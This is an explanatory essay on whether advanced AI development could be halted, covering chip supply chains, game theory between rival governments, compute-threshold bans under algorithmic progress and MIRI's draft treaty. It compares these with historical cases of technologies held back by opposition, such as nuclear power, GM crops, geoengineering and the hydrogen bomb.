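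*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that sensible parties wouldn't behave as the basic model assumes, because a group about to act alone should ask why nineteen others with similar information have decided not to. Bostrom and colleagues had already considered this and calculated that, under simple assumptions, each of four parties should act only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. The reply adds that a majority vote would do much better still. But this advice is for people who care only about the common good, and a company that expects to profit from building has less reason to follow it.

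### Who could refuse to supply an AI developer?

Training a leading AI model currently looks more like the case with suppliers, although very few of the suppliers are irreplaceable. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use and relies mainly on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make the most advanced ones. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print very fine patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines.

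ASML is therefore close to a veto point, meaning a person, firm or body whose refusal is enough to stop a project. Nvidia isn't quite one, since Google trains models on chips it designs itself, though Google also depends on TSMC to make them. Chinese manufacturers can make AI chips with older machines, but they make fewer of them and the chips are less capable.

This concentration may last for some time. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, thinks it unlikely that anyone will soon find a way to make AI chips without enormous factories, because new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. (This is a different Barnett from the co-founder of Mechanize. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, the organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded.)

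Even a complete refusal by ASML would take time to have much effect, because TSMC could keep using the machines it has and developers could keep using the chips they own. ASML, TSMC and Nvidia also make their money by selling to the AI industry, so their governments are much more likely than the companies to cut off AI developers. The export controls on China show that governments are willing to use this power against a rival.

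Electricity gives opponents less control, and its use is more helpful for finding developers than for stopping them. Peter Barnett says that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, 100,000 chips would draw 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. That much power use is hard to hide, but if the local utility refuses to supply it, a developer can build in another state or country, or burn gas on site.

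Few developers can afford to compete at the frontier of AI. According to *Our latest work*, from the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. But the leaders are close together. On the capability index in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's best model scored 166 in September 2026 and Anthropic's 164. If either company stopped, the other would take its place almost at once.

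*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years. A handful of governments could therefore delay today's leading projects, but only while other developers still needed what those governments control.

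### What would make two governments hold back?

Governments that could stop AI also have to want to. Consider two rivals, such as the United States and China, who each choose whether to build. The numbers show how much each outcome is worth to them:

| Outcome | Ordinary race | Shared danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| Both build | 1 each | 1 each |
| One builds alone | 4 for the builder, 0 for the other | 2 for the builder, 0 for the other |

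In the ordinary race, building is always better. It earns 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival builds. Both therefore build and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) describes voluntary guidelines for ethical AI research as a problem of this general kind, because each developer has an incentive to ignore the guidelines, which often lack effective enforcement.

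In the second game, the lone builder gets only 2 because it is exposed to the danger it creates. As in Grace's example with a 50 per cent chance of disaster, each side now does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint is stable but mistrust can still keep them racing. With these numbers, a player should hold back only if its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same.

That level of trust is much harder to reach in a larger group. Suppose twenty players face the same payoffs, and a single builder is enough to make restraint fail for the rest. Each player must then believe there is a better than 50 per cent chance that all nineteen others will hold back. If their decisions are independent, each must be at least 96.4 per cent likely to hold back. At 95 per cent, the chance that all nineteen do so is only 38 per cent, and a player who knows this does better by building.

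People disagree about which game describes advanced AI. The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (act65, 2025) argues that AI is a permanent prisoner's dilemma. Overfishing and climate change eventually do enough visible damage to make cooperation worthwhile, but with AI the damage may come too late and the gain from building alone is far larger. By contrast, Yudkowsky and Soares believe that superintelligence would kill its own builders, which implies a shared danger. They repeat this point in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

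Governments will act on the game they think they are in. A review of the book in Lawfare identifies three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals could actually overthrow humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. A government that is optimistic about any of these may believe it is in an ordinary race and build AI regardless of what its rival does. A frightened rival that expects this will prefer a payoff of 1 to a payoff of 0 and build as well.

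Enforcement can help by changing the payoffs. In the ordinary race, building alone is worth only one unit more than mutual restraint, so a penalty of slightly more than one unit would remove the temptation if it were certain to be imposed. The penalty has to be larger when cheating is harder to detect. If the other side would detect a secret project only half the time, the penalty would have to be more than two units.

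### How long would it take to outgrow a ban?

Cheating gets easier to hide as training needs less compute. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100 times as much compute as anyone could use in secret, and better methods cut the requirement to a third of its previous level every year. After *t* years the requirement is 3ᵗ times smaller, so the ban holds until 3ᵗ reaches 100, which takes log 100 ÷ log 3, or about 4.2 years.

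Until recently, a common estimate was a threefold fall each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists several figures of about three or four. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six, based on a 2024 study. But in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho's best guess is a tenfold fall each year. At that rate the ban would last only two years. Ho thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

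| Yearly fall in compute needed | Ban lasts, if a dangerous model needs 100 times what can be hidden | Ban lasts, if it needs 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10-fold | 2.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 50-fold | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |

Some estimates are higher still. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 60-fold algorithmic progress per year with one way of weighting the data and 16-fold with another, and forecasts about 20-fold over the following year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes direct estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, but calls the method quite unreliable. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use, so these estimates often rest on only a few models.

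Progress would probably be slower under a ban, because much of the measured improvement comes from followers matching what a leader has already done, sometimes by training on the leader's output. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of a larger model's abilities for about 3 per cent of the training compute. A secret project could copy existing models this way, but it couldn't copy a dangerous model that nobody had built.

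A limit on the size of training runs might also slow the discovery of better methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the improvement between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes that help more in larger training runs. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind modern language models. In the experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a tiny training run, and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. If this pattern holds, small secret projects would gain less from new methods than Ho's tenfold figure suggests. But the paper's conclusion extrapolates from small experiments to training runs about 100,000 times larger.

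Other effects would shorten the ban. For example, if secret projects doubled their compute each year while the amount they needed fell to a third, the gap would shrink by a factor of six each year, and the ban would last 2.6 years instead of 4.2.

Starting the ban earlier wouldn't necessarily make it last until a later date. If research continues at the same pace, a dangerous model will need little enough compute to train in secret by the same date, whether the ban began this year or last. Governments that want more time also have to slow the research or reduce the amount of compute that people can hide. If a dangerous model needs a hundred times more compute than people can hide, making the ban last twenty years would mean slowing research until the compute requirement fell by a factor of only 1.26 each year.

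### MIRI's draft treaty

The draft by Scher and colleagues, who also work at MIRI, is meant to last for decades if necessary, so it restricts both chips and research. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the largest runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the proposed maximum.

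Companies could keep running existing models, but anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips there until engineers developed reliable monitoring devices to build into them. Intelligence agencies and police would look for unreported chips through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers.

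Sixteen chips, each running at about half of its theoretical 10¹⁵ operations per second, would pass the 10²² threshold in about two weeks and complete roughly 2.5 × 10²³ operations in a year. That is about 400 times less than a training run of 10²⁶ operations. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model fell tenfold a year, an unmonitored group of sixteen chips could match the larger run in 2.6 years. If it fell threefold a year, this would take about five and a half years. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, but controlling chips alone clearly couldn't sustain the treaty for decades.

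That is why Scher and colleagues also want to ban research that would make general AI more capable or help people evade monitoring. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they worry that ordinary home computers would otherwise become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research. Governments would monitor these people through interviews, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work.

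The treaty would start with the United States and China, so twenty governments would not have to agree at once. The two would form an executive council and later admit other states with power or influence over AI. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join once the two strongest have done so. Countries that refuse would face export controls and sanctions, and members could disrupt dangerous projects if those measures fail. The treaty would therefore need only a few willing governments at first, but they would have to stay willing for decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to agree to it.

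Even willing governments might find it hard to trust each other. Peter Barnett points out that countries might stockpile chips before a ban, or refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. A country with no secret chips would still have to convince its rivals that it had none. He sees a partial precedent in the nuclear inspections that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted under the START treaties.

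Developers might also learn to train one large model across many small groups of chips, each within the legal limit. Peter Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored groups, reducing their permitted size, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. Each measure would make the treaty more intrusive, and a skilled developer might disguise the traffic.

A government that could locate every large group of chips and question researchers about their work might abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think the alternative is worse, because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence could give one to ten people unrivalled power. This reply is convincing only if somebody would otherwise build superintelligence soon. Citizens would live under surveillance even if the danger turned out to be exaggerated.

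Another objection is that the treaty isn't strict enough. Because it lets countries keep their chips, a government that left could quickly start a large training run. Scher and colleagues say that if countries dismantled their chips and factories, as Krueger has proposed, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They chose the weaker version because it lets people keep using today's AI, which should make the treaty easier to accept.

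The treaty is designed to stop development before AI can automate AI research, and it may already be too late for that. Once such a model exists, governments have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Peter Barnett says that a model that needed up to 100,000 chips to train can run on a small group of them. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024) proposed limiting how fast models run as well as how much compute goes into training them, but enforcing a limit on running models would require monitoring much smaller groups of chips.

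If Amodei is right that AI is already speeding up its own development, questioning human researchers would miss a growing share of the work that the treaty is meant to stop. Governments could still ban large training runs, but existing models might help secret projects find ways to use less compute. Scher and colleagues foresee that leaders might eventually have to weigh the risk that a secret project will succeed against the risk of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

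## Civilian technologies that opposition held back

MIRI's treaty would require governments to forgo something valuable for decades. Governments have done this with several civilian technologies, although it is often hard to tell how much they gave up or whether opposition was the reason.

AI Impacts collects cases in which somebody had a strong incentive to pursue a technology but held back for ethical reasons or because it might harm other people. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger has investigated three. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what the world lost:

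| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone |
|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | Large countries and global organisations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
| Vaccine challenge trials | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during the Covid-19 pandemic |

AI Impacts mainly doubts whether anyone could have collected the money in these cases. Cooling the planet might be worth a trillion dollars to the world, but nobody could charge the world for it, so the financial incentive might have been closer to $10 billion than $1 trillion. Some of the benefits could have been collected, since replacing coal with nuclear power could save the United States tens of billions of dollars a year. But if nobody could profit from a technology, its absence is little evidence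 about whether people build whatever is rewarding.

### Nuclear power

France shows that building many reactors quickly was feasible. After the oil shock of 1973, its government committed to nuclear power, and the state-owned utility EDF built more than fifty reactors in about 25 years. They still supply around two-thirds of the country's electricity. France had an anti-nuclear movement too. A protester died in a clash with police in 1977, and in 1981 President Mitterrand cancelled a plant in Brittany after years of local resistance. But the state owned the utility and controlled planning, so objectors had few ways to stop the other plants.

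When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, Italy had three working nuclear power stations and had already shut down a fourth. In a referendum the next year, large majorities voted against nuclear power on three questions. These concerned matters such as the state's power to override local councils when choosing sites, and none proposed a ban. The government treated the result as a rejection of nuclear power, and the last reactors closed in 1990. A later government tried to bring nuclear power back, but 94 per cent of voters rejected the plan in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident in Japan. Italy has since imported a lot of electricity, much of it from France. In 2025 its cabinet approved a bill to allow reactors again.

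Germany reversed its policy more often. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed to phase out nuclear power, but in 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives. Huge protests followed the Fukushima accident, and Merkel, facing state elections in which the Greens were gaining, reversed the extension within months. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, despite the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

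By one estimate, the 2010 extension was worth €73 billion in extra profits to the owners of those reactors. They sued and eventually settled for about €2.4 billion. AI Impacts' doubt is therefore weaker in Germany's case, because the government stopped identifiable companies that expected to make a lot of money.

The argument that opposition held back nuclear power in the United States is mostly about cost. AI Impacts dates American resistance from 1964, when a Californian utility abandoned a reactor at Bodega Bay after local people campaigned against it and geologists found a fault running through the site. AI Impacts says safety oversight has since made American plants ten times as expensive to build. Regulators changed the rules while plants were under construction, and lawsuits added delays during which builders kept paying interest.

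Some explanations for the decline in reactor construction don't involve opposition. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after 1973, interest rates rose, and utilities had cancelled dozens of reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Engineers led by Philip Eash-Gates reported in 2020 that indirect expenses such as supervising workers accounted for more than half of the rise in the cost of building American reactors between 1976 and 1987. They also found that safety rules explained only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings. The effects of safety rules and indirect expenses overlap, because stricter rules require more supervision.

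France should help separate them, but researchers disagree about France too. Arnulf Grubler argued in 2010 that French nuclear costs had risen steeply despite steady government support. Figures that France's national auditors published in 2012 showed a much slower rise. Evidently, a nuclear plant can far exceed its budget even in a country whose government wants it. EDF's newest reactor, at Flamanville, joined the grid in December 2024, twelve years late and at about four times its original budget.

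Opposition probably raised American construction costs, but a tenfold increase is too much to blame on safety rules alone. Italy and Germany are better evidence that opposition can work, because they closed reactors they had already built, which construction costs can't explain.

Voters could also reject nuclear power without facing blackouts, because all these countries could use coal, gas or imported electricity instead.

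### Genetically modified crops

American farmers began planting genetically modified (GM) crops on a large scale in 1996. Most early varieties either tolerated a weedkiller or produced their own insecticide, which saved farmers money but offered shoppers very little. Monsanto, one of the main producers, knew how the benefits would be divided. Worldwide sales of GM seed rose from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999.

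GM crops reached Europe when two unrelated events were making many people warier of what scientists and regulators were doing with animals and food. In March 1996 the British government admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, and in February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM crops rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain. The protests were small but attracted a lot of press coverage, and by late 1998 Green parties were in the French and German governments.

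Campaigners pressed supermarkets to remove GM ingredients from their products, and the big chains did so in 1998 and 1999. Several governments banned crops that the European Union had already approved. In June 1999 five of them said they would block further approvals, which they could do because approval needed much more than a simple majority. The EU approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delay had broken trade rules.

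The ruling made little difference to what European farmers planted. In 2018 they grew around 0.1 million hectares of GM crops, compared with more than 70 million in the United States and about 50 million in Brazil. Although opponents largely kept GM crops out of Europe's fields, Europe imports millions of tonnes of GM soya a year to feed its animals.

Charlie Harrison, who studied the campaign in 2023, concluded that campaigners had overcome industries that wanted GM crops. Protectionism is an alternative explanation, since European farmers had reason to fear American competition, but Harrison found no alliance between environmentalists and protectionists. The campaigners' task was easy in one respect, because ordinary maize was a nearly perfect substitute and shoppers who refused GM food gave up almost nothing.

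Europe has recently become more welcoming to newer methods that make small, targeted changes to a plant's own genes. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that existing GM law covered plants made this way. According to the European Commission, a law adopted in June 2026 will relax the rules from 17 July 2028. Once officials have verified that conventional breeding could have produced a plant's limited changes, they will treat the plant like any other crop. Plants with more extensive changes will still need a risk assessment and authorisation.

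The European Parliament insisted on an exception for plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides, as Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation* reports. These traits made the first GM crops profitable. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) add in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that the EU still has no similar route for gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms. The campaigns of the 1990s therefore still influence what European farmers can plant.

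### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, most likely by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere. Aircraft can already carry small amounts that high, but a lasting programme would probably need a new fleet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year.

The whole world might gain trillions of dollars from cooling the planet, but any one actor would gain much less. AI Impacts estimates that a large country would gain around $10 billion a year beyond what its existing climate policies achieve. A coastal city could build flood defences for the same money or less, and an oil company that tried to cool the planet might lose important markets. Large countries are therefore the only plausible candidates, and $10 billion a year may not be worth a dispute with every other government over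 the weather.

Opponents have mostly acted at the research stage. Before 2006, scientists published only one or two papers a year on the subject, because their colleagues regarded it as taboo. Then the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate, broke the taboo, and by 2009 there were more than fifty papers a year. Outdoor experiments have been harder to carry out.

In 2011 a British project called SPICE planned to pump two bathloads of water up a hose to a balloon one kilometre above a deserted field. The ETC Group, a campaign organisation, called it a "Trojan hose", and more than fifty groups signed its open letter. The project had announced its first postponement earlier on the day of the letter, so the letter can't have caused it.

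SPICE cancelled the test in 2012. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon* (2012) quotes the project's leader, Matt Watson, who blamed the lack of international rules and a patent application that most of the team had learned about only a year into the project. Nature's *A charter for geoengineering* reports that Watson considered the patent a decisive factor. Hugh Hunt, an engineer on the project and one of the patent's applicants, said instead that the funder had withheld permission pending public consultation and the team was tired of waiting. Campaigners may still have had an indirect effect, because the team expected them to object.

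The end of Harvard's SCoPEx project was a clearer victory for opponents. Its researchers wanted to release a small quantity of particles from a high-altitude balloon and measure how they behaved. They planned a test flight without particles over northern Sweden for June 2021. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous Saami people, objected along with Swedish environmental groups, and the researchers postponed the flight. They never rescheduled it, and Harvard announced the end of the project in March 2024. In *Controversial Harvard Geoengineering Project Abandoned After Advisory Committee Report*, Frumkin and Peng quote David Keith, one of the project's founders, as saying that news coverage and activists' pressure had complicated the experiment. Keith had also left Harvard for the University of Chicago in 2023, which probably made the project harder to continue.

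Private companies don't need a university's approval. In 2022 an American start-up, Make Sunsets, released balloons in Mexico that carried a few grams of sulphur each, and began selling "cooling credits". Mexico's government responded in January 2023 by announcing a ban, and the company carried on in the United States. By December 2026 it had enough cash for another 13 months, according to Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*

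Hiar (2026), in *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed*, reports that Stardust Solutions, a far more serious venture, has raised $75 million and hopes governments will pay it to spray millions of tons of silica particles. In a 2023 presentation to investors, Stardust envisioned full deployment as soon as 2035 and revenue of about $1.5 billion a year, though it says the presentation is out of date. That revenue would be at most about 0.15 per cent of AI Impacts' estimate of the benefit to the world, but the prospect of it was apparently enough to attract investors.

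Stardust's chief executive has said that the company won't deploy its technology until governments authorise it, according to *Stardust Solutions, a Geoengineering Startup, Raises $60 Million* (Meyer, 2025). The company planned to begin contained outdoor experiments in 2026, but SRM360's *Stardust* reports that the company has no current plans for outdoor tests. Bostrom and colleagues imagined twenty nations that could each cool the planet alone, but this may be harder in practice. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's conclusion that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature.

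Slow progress may also have causes other than opposition. Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, blames a disorganised field in which researchers and funders pursue separate questions without a shared plan. Both the disorganisation and the taboo may be easing. In October 2026 more than 250 people met in Reykjavik for a summit on deliberately intervening in the climate. Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes a field that is starting to operate more openly, though its members still disagree about money, governance and deployment. So far, opponents have delayed the research, but governments may not have wanted to deploy the technology yet anyway, since the worst effects of warming are still to come.

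### Vaccine challenge trials

In a challenge trial, researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them, which can be much quicker than waiting for them to catch the disease. AI Impacts thinks such trials might have brought forward the Covid-19 vaccines by more than a month. But nobody ran one for a Covid-19 vaccine until regulators had approved several.

Opponents did not need to campaign against Covid-19 trials, because institutions had adopted the objections long before. After scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, Congress passed a law in 1974 that led to today's system of ethics boards. Boards get the blame when a volunteer dies in a trial they approved, but little credit when a trial saves lives. AI Impacts thinks this makes them too cautious.

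The boards have not ruled out challenge trials altogether. Researchers ran at least sixty between 1970 and 2018. Covid-19 challenge trials also faced practical obstacles. Scientists first had to prepare a suitable dose of the virus, and tests on young, healthy volunteers could not show how well a vaccine would protect the elderly. Ordinary trials also went quickly because so many people were catching the disease.

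The estimate of lives lost is particularly uncertain. AI Impacts gives a range of 100,000 to a million in its table, but only "many thousands" in its summary of the same research. Even if an earlier vaccine would have saved that many people, it is unclear how much more money Pfizer or Moderna would have made from it.

### Human cloning and embryo editing

Dolly the sheep made human cloning look possible, and governments reacted quickly. Nineteen European countries signed an agreement against it in January 1998, and Britain passed a ban in 2001. The US Congress never passed one, although several states did. As far as anyone knows, nobody has produced a cloned baby.

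Human cloning is a less impressive case of restraint than it sounds. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and scientists did not announce the first monkeys cloned by the same method until 2018. Trying to clone people would have meant many failed pregnancies and probably some very sick children. Few people wanted a clone, and infertile couples could use IVF or a donor.

Editing the genes of embryos has more obvious uses, and one scientist has already done it. In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the following year. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The case is close to an example of the unilateralist's curse, because almost everyone in the field thought it was too early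 and the one who disagreed went ahead.

But nobody is known to have repeated the experiment. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies with edited embryos, and that none explicitly allowed them. Since 2015, Congress has used a clause in its annual spending laws to stop US regulators from considering applications for trials of such pregnancies.

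Safety is a large part of the explanation. Editing can change the wrong genes or alter only some of an embryo's cells. Most couples who carry a serious genetic disease also have an alternative, since clinics can test several embryos and implant a healthy one.

Investors have nevertheless become interested. In 2025 an American company called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study embryo editing, with OpenAI's Sam Altman among its backers. Another company, Manhattan Genomics, started the same year. Both said they would begin with research. AI Impacts lists human genetic engineering as a plausible case of resisted temptation but has not investigated it. If the method becomes safe and parents will pay for it, the bans will come under much more pressure than they have so far.

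### The American supersonic airliner

In 1963 President Kennedy committed the United States to building a supersonic airliner to compete with the Anglo-French Concorde. Boeing won the contract with the 2707, designed to fly at nearly three times the speed of sound. The government agreed to pay most of the development costs.

Many Americans objected to the noise of supersonic flight. In 1964 officials subjected Oklahoma City to more than 1,200 sonic booms over six months, and about a quarter of residents told interviewers that they could not learn to live with them. More than thirty environmental, labour and consumer groups eventually lobbied Congress against Boeing's planned supersonic airliner. In March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 to stop paying for it. Boeing could not afford to continue alone, so opponents only had to persuade Congress to end public funding.

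The aircraft's problems also helped its opponents. Boeing had already dropped the original movable wings because they were too heavy, and costs kept rising. Harrison thinks these problems may have mattered more than the protests.

Concorde suggests what might have happened otherwise. Britain and France kept funding it, and it carried passengers from 1976 until 2003, so the technology worked. But only British Airways and Air France bought it, and the two governments never recovered their costs, so Congress may have saved American taxpayers from a similar loss. The United States also made Concorde less useful by banning civilian supersonic flights over land in 1973. In June 2025, President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban.

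### How much did the protests matter?

Harrison has tried to estimate how much protests raised the chance of several outcomes. His estimates are 30–50 percentage points for Europe's moratorium on GM crops and 10–30 for Germany's nuclear phase-out. For the cancellation of two geoengineering experiments, they are 30–60 points for SCoPEx and 10–30 for SPICE.

If protests raised the chance of Europe adopting the moratorium by 50 percentage points, that chance would have been at most 50 per cent without them. If protests raised the chance of Germany's phase-out by 10 points, it could still have had a 90 per cent chance of happening without them. In his first version, Harrison in effect assumed that protests made each outcome certain. He revised it after a reader pointed out that an outcome can occur even if it wasn't certain.

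These estimates are informed guesses. Harrison spent only two to four hours on most of the cases, though he spent 70 to 80 hours on GM crops and surveyed six historians. He discloses that he has taken part in protests against AI. Because he looked for cases in which protesters might have succeeded, his estimates can't show how often protests fail.

The table counts a technology as redirected if one country gave it up while others continued.

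| Case | What held it back | How long | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in Italy | Referendums after Chernobyl and Fukushima | No reactors since 1990 | Redirection, to imports and fossil fuels |
| Nuclear power in Germany | Phase-out law | No reactors since 2023 | Redirection, to other energy sources |
| Nuclear power in the United States | High costs, partly due to regulation and lawsuits | Very few new reactors ordered since the 1970s | Delay, and redirection to coal and gas |
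| GM crops in Europe | Blocked approvals and pressure on supermarkets | No approvals from 1998 to 2004, and little planting since | Redirection, mainly to the Americas |
| Solar geoengineering | A research taboo and opposition to experiments | Taboo until 2006, with few outdoor tests since | Delay |
| Challenge trials for Covid-19 vaccines | Medical ethics rules and practical obstacles | Until after the first vaccines were approved | Delay |
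| Human cloning | National bans, safety problems and weak demand | Since 1997 | Prevention so far, though it may prove to be a delay |
| Embryo editing | National bans and safety problems | No known births from new attempts since 2019 | Delay, after one scientist went ahead |
| American supersonic airliner | Congress ended funding | Since 1971 | Redirection, as Britain and France flew Concorde |

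## Weapons built over objections and weapons given up

Weapons are a harder test of opposition than civilian technologies, because a country that refuses a new weapon may have to face a rival that has one. The rival can gain from the weapon almost as soon as it has it. There is also often no substitute for a weapon, whereas a country that refuses genetically modified maize can grow ordinary maize. Governments have still given up quite a few weapons, though seldom only because people thought them wrong.

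### What the atomic scientists objected to in 1945

*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) finds that virtually no scientist challenged the development of the atomic bomb before Germany's defeat in May 1945. The protests after that concerned what the government would do with the bomb. In June a committee of scientists in Chicago, chaired by James Franck, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan, and warned that a surprise attack would make an arms race more likely. In July the physicist Leo Szilard collected about 70 signatures on a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the detailed terms of surrender and had refused them.

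Truman probably never saw Szilard's petition before the bombing of Hiroshima. Szilard dated the final version 17 July, the day after the first atomic test, so it came too late to stop the United States from building the bomb.

### The hydrogen bomb and its opponents

Scientists opposed the hydrogen bomb much earlier, when nobody knew how to make one. An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms, while a hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to fuse hydrogen atoms. Its designers can enlarge the explosion by adding deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen. American physicists had discussed the idea since 1942. It became urgent in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb and several scientists, including Edward Teller, called for a crash programme.

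The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran America's nuclear weapons work, consulted its scientific advisers on the General Advisory Committee (1949). They met in October under Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. None of the eight members present endorsed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Six of them wrote that the bomb "should never be produced" because it might become a weapon of genocide, and hoped that American restraint would set an example.

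The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop one. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because any country developing the bomb would have to test it, and other countries would very probably detect the test.

The committee gave "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years. The six members who rejected the bomb outright added that it was "by no means certain" that anyone could develop it at all, a question only a full test could settle.

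Members also doubted that the bomb was worth its cost. Lee DuBridge, president of the California Institute of Technology, pointed out that a bomb with 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb would destroy only about 100 times the area, because area grows with energy to the power of two-thirds. He thought thirty atomic bombs could do the same job against any realistic target, and that each hydrogen bomb would use the material and reactor time needed for eight atomic ones. Allowing for other costs, he estimated that destroying a given area would be only two or three times cheaper with hydrogen bombs.

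The commissioners voted three to two to side with their advisers, but the opponents had few allies elsewhere. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed forces, said it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the bomb if the United States did not. Secretary of State Dean Acheson listened to Oppenheimer and reportedly asked afterwards how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm by example.

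Truman approved the hydrogen bomb project on 31 January 1950, in a seven-minute meeting. In a poll taken around that time, 73 per cent of Americans supported the bomb and 18 per cent opposed it, yet about half wanted to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first. By March, 68 per cent wanted to try for international control before going ahead, although more than three-fifths expected the attempt to fail. The public had heard little from the scientists who knew most about the bomb, because Truman had forbidden government employees and advisers to discuss it. Galison and Bernstein doubt that the scientists on either side decisively influenced his decision.

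### A "technically sweet" design

In March 1950, after learning that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had spied for the Soviet Union, Truman secretly ordered preparations for producing the hydrogen bomb. Nobody yet had a working design, and over the following months calculations by Fermi and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested that the fusion reaction would die out.

The existing design also needed a lot of tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that reactors could make only by producing less plutonium. Wellerstein (2015), in *Oppenheimer, Unredacted*, calculates that making each gram of tritium meant giving up about 80 grams of plutonium. In November 1950 the commission's chairman told a congressional committee that one hydrogen bomb might take as much material as 100 or 150 ordinary atomic bombs.

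Los Alamos also had trouble recruiting physicists. Its director blamed this partly on Oppenheimer's and Hans Bethe's lack of enthusiasm. Bethe, a leading theorist, had refused to work on the hydrogen bomb because he thought it morally wrong, but he agreed to help after the Korean War began in June 1950. In Atomic Archive's *Testimony in the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, he says he mainly hoped to prove the bomb impossible, which he thought would have been the best security for the United States.

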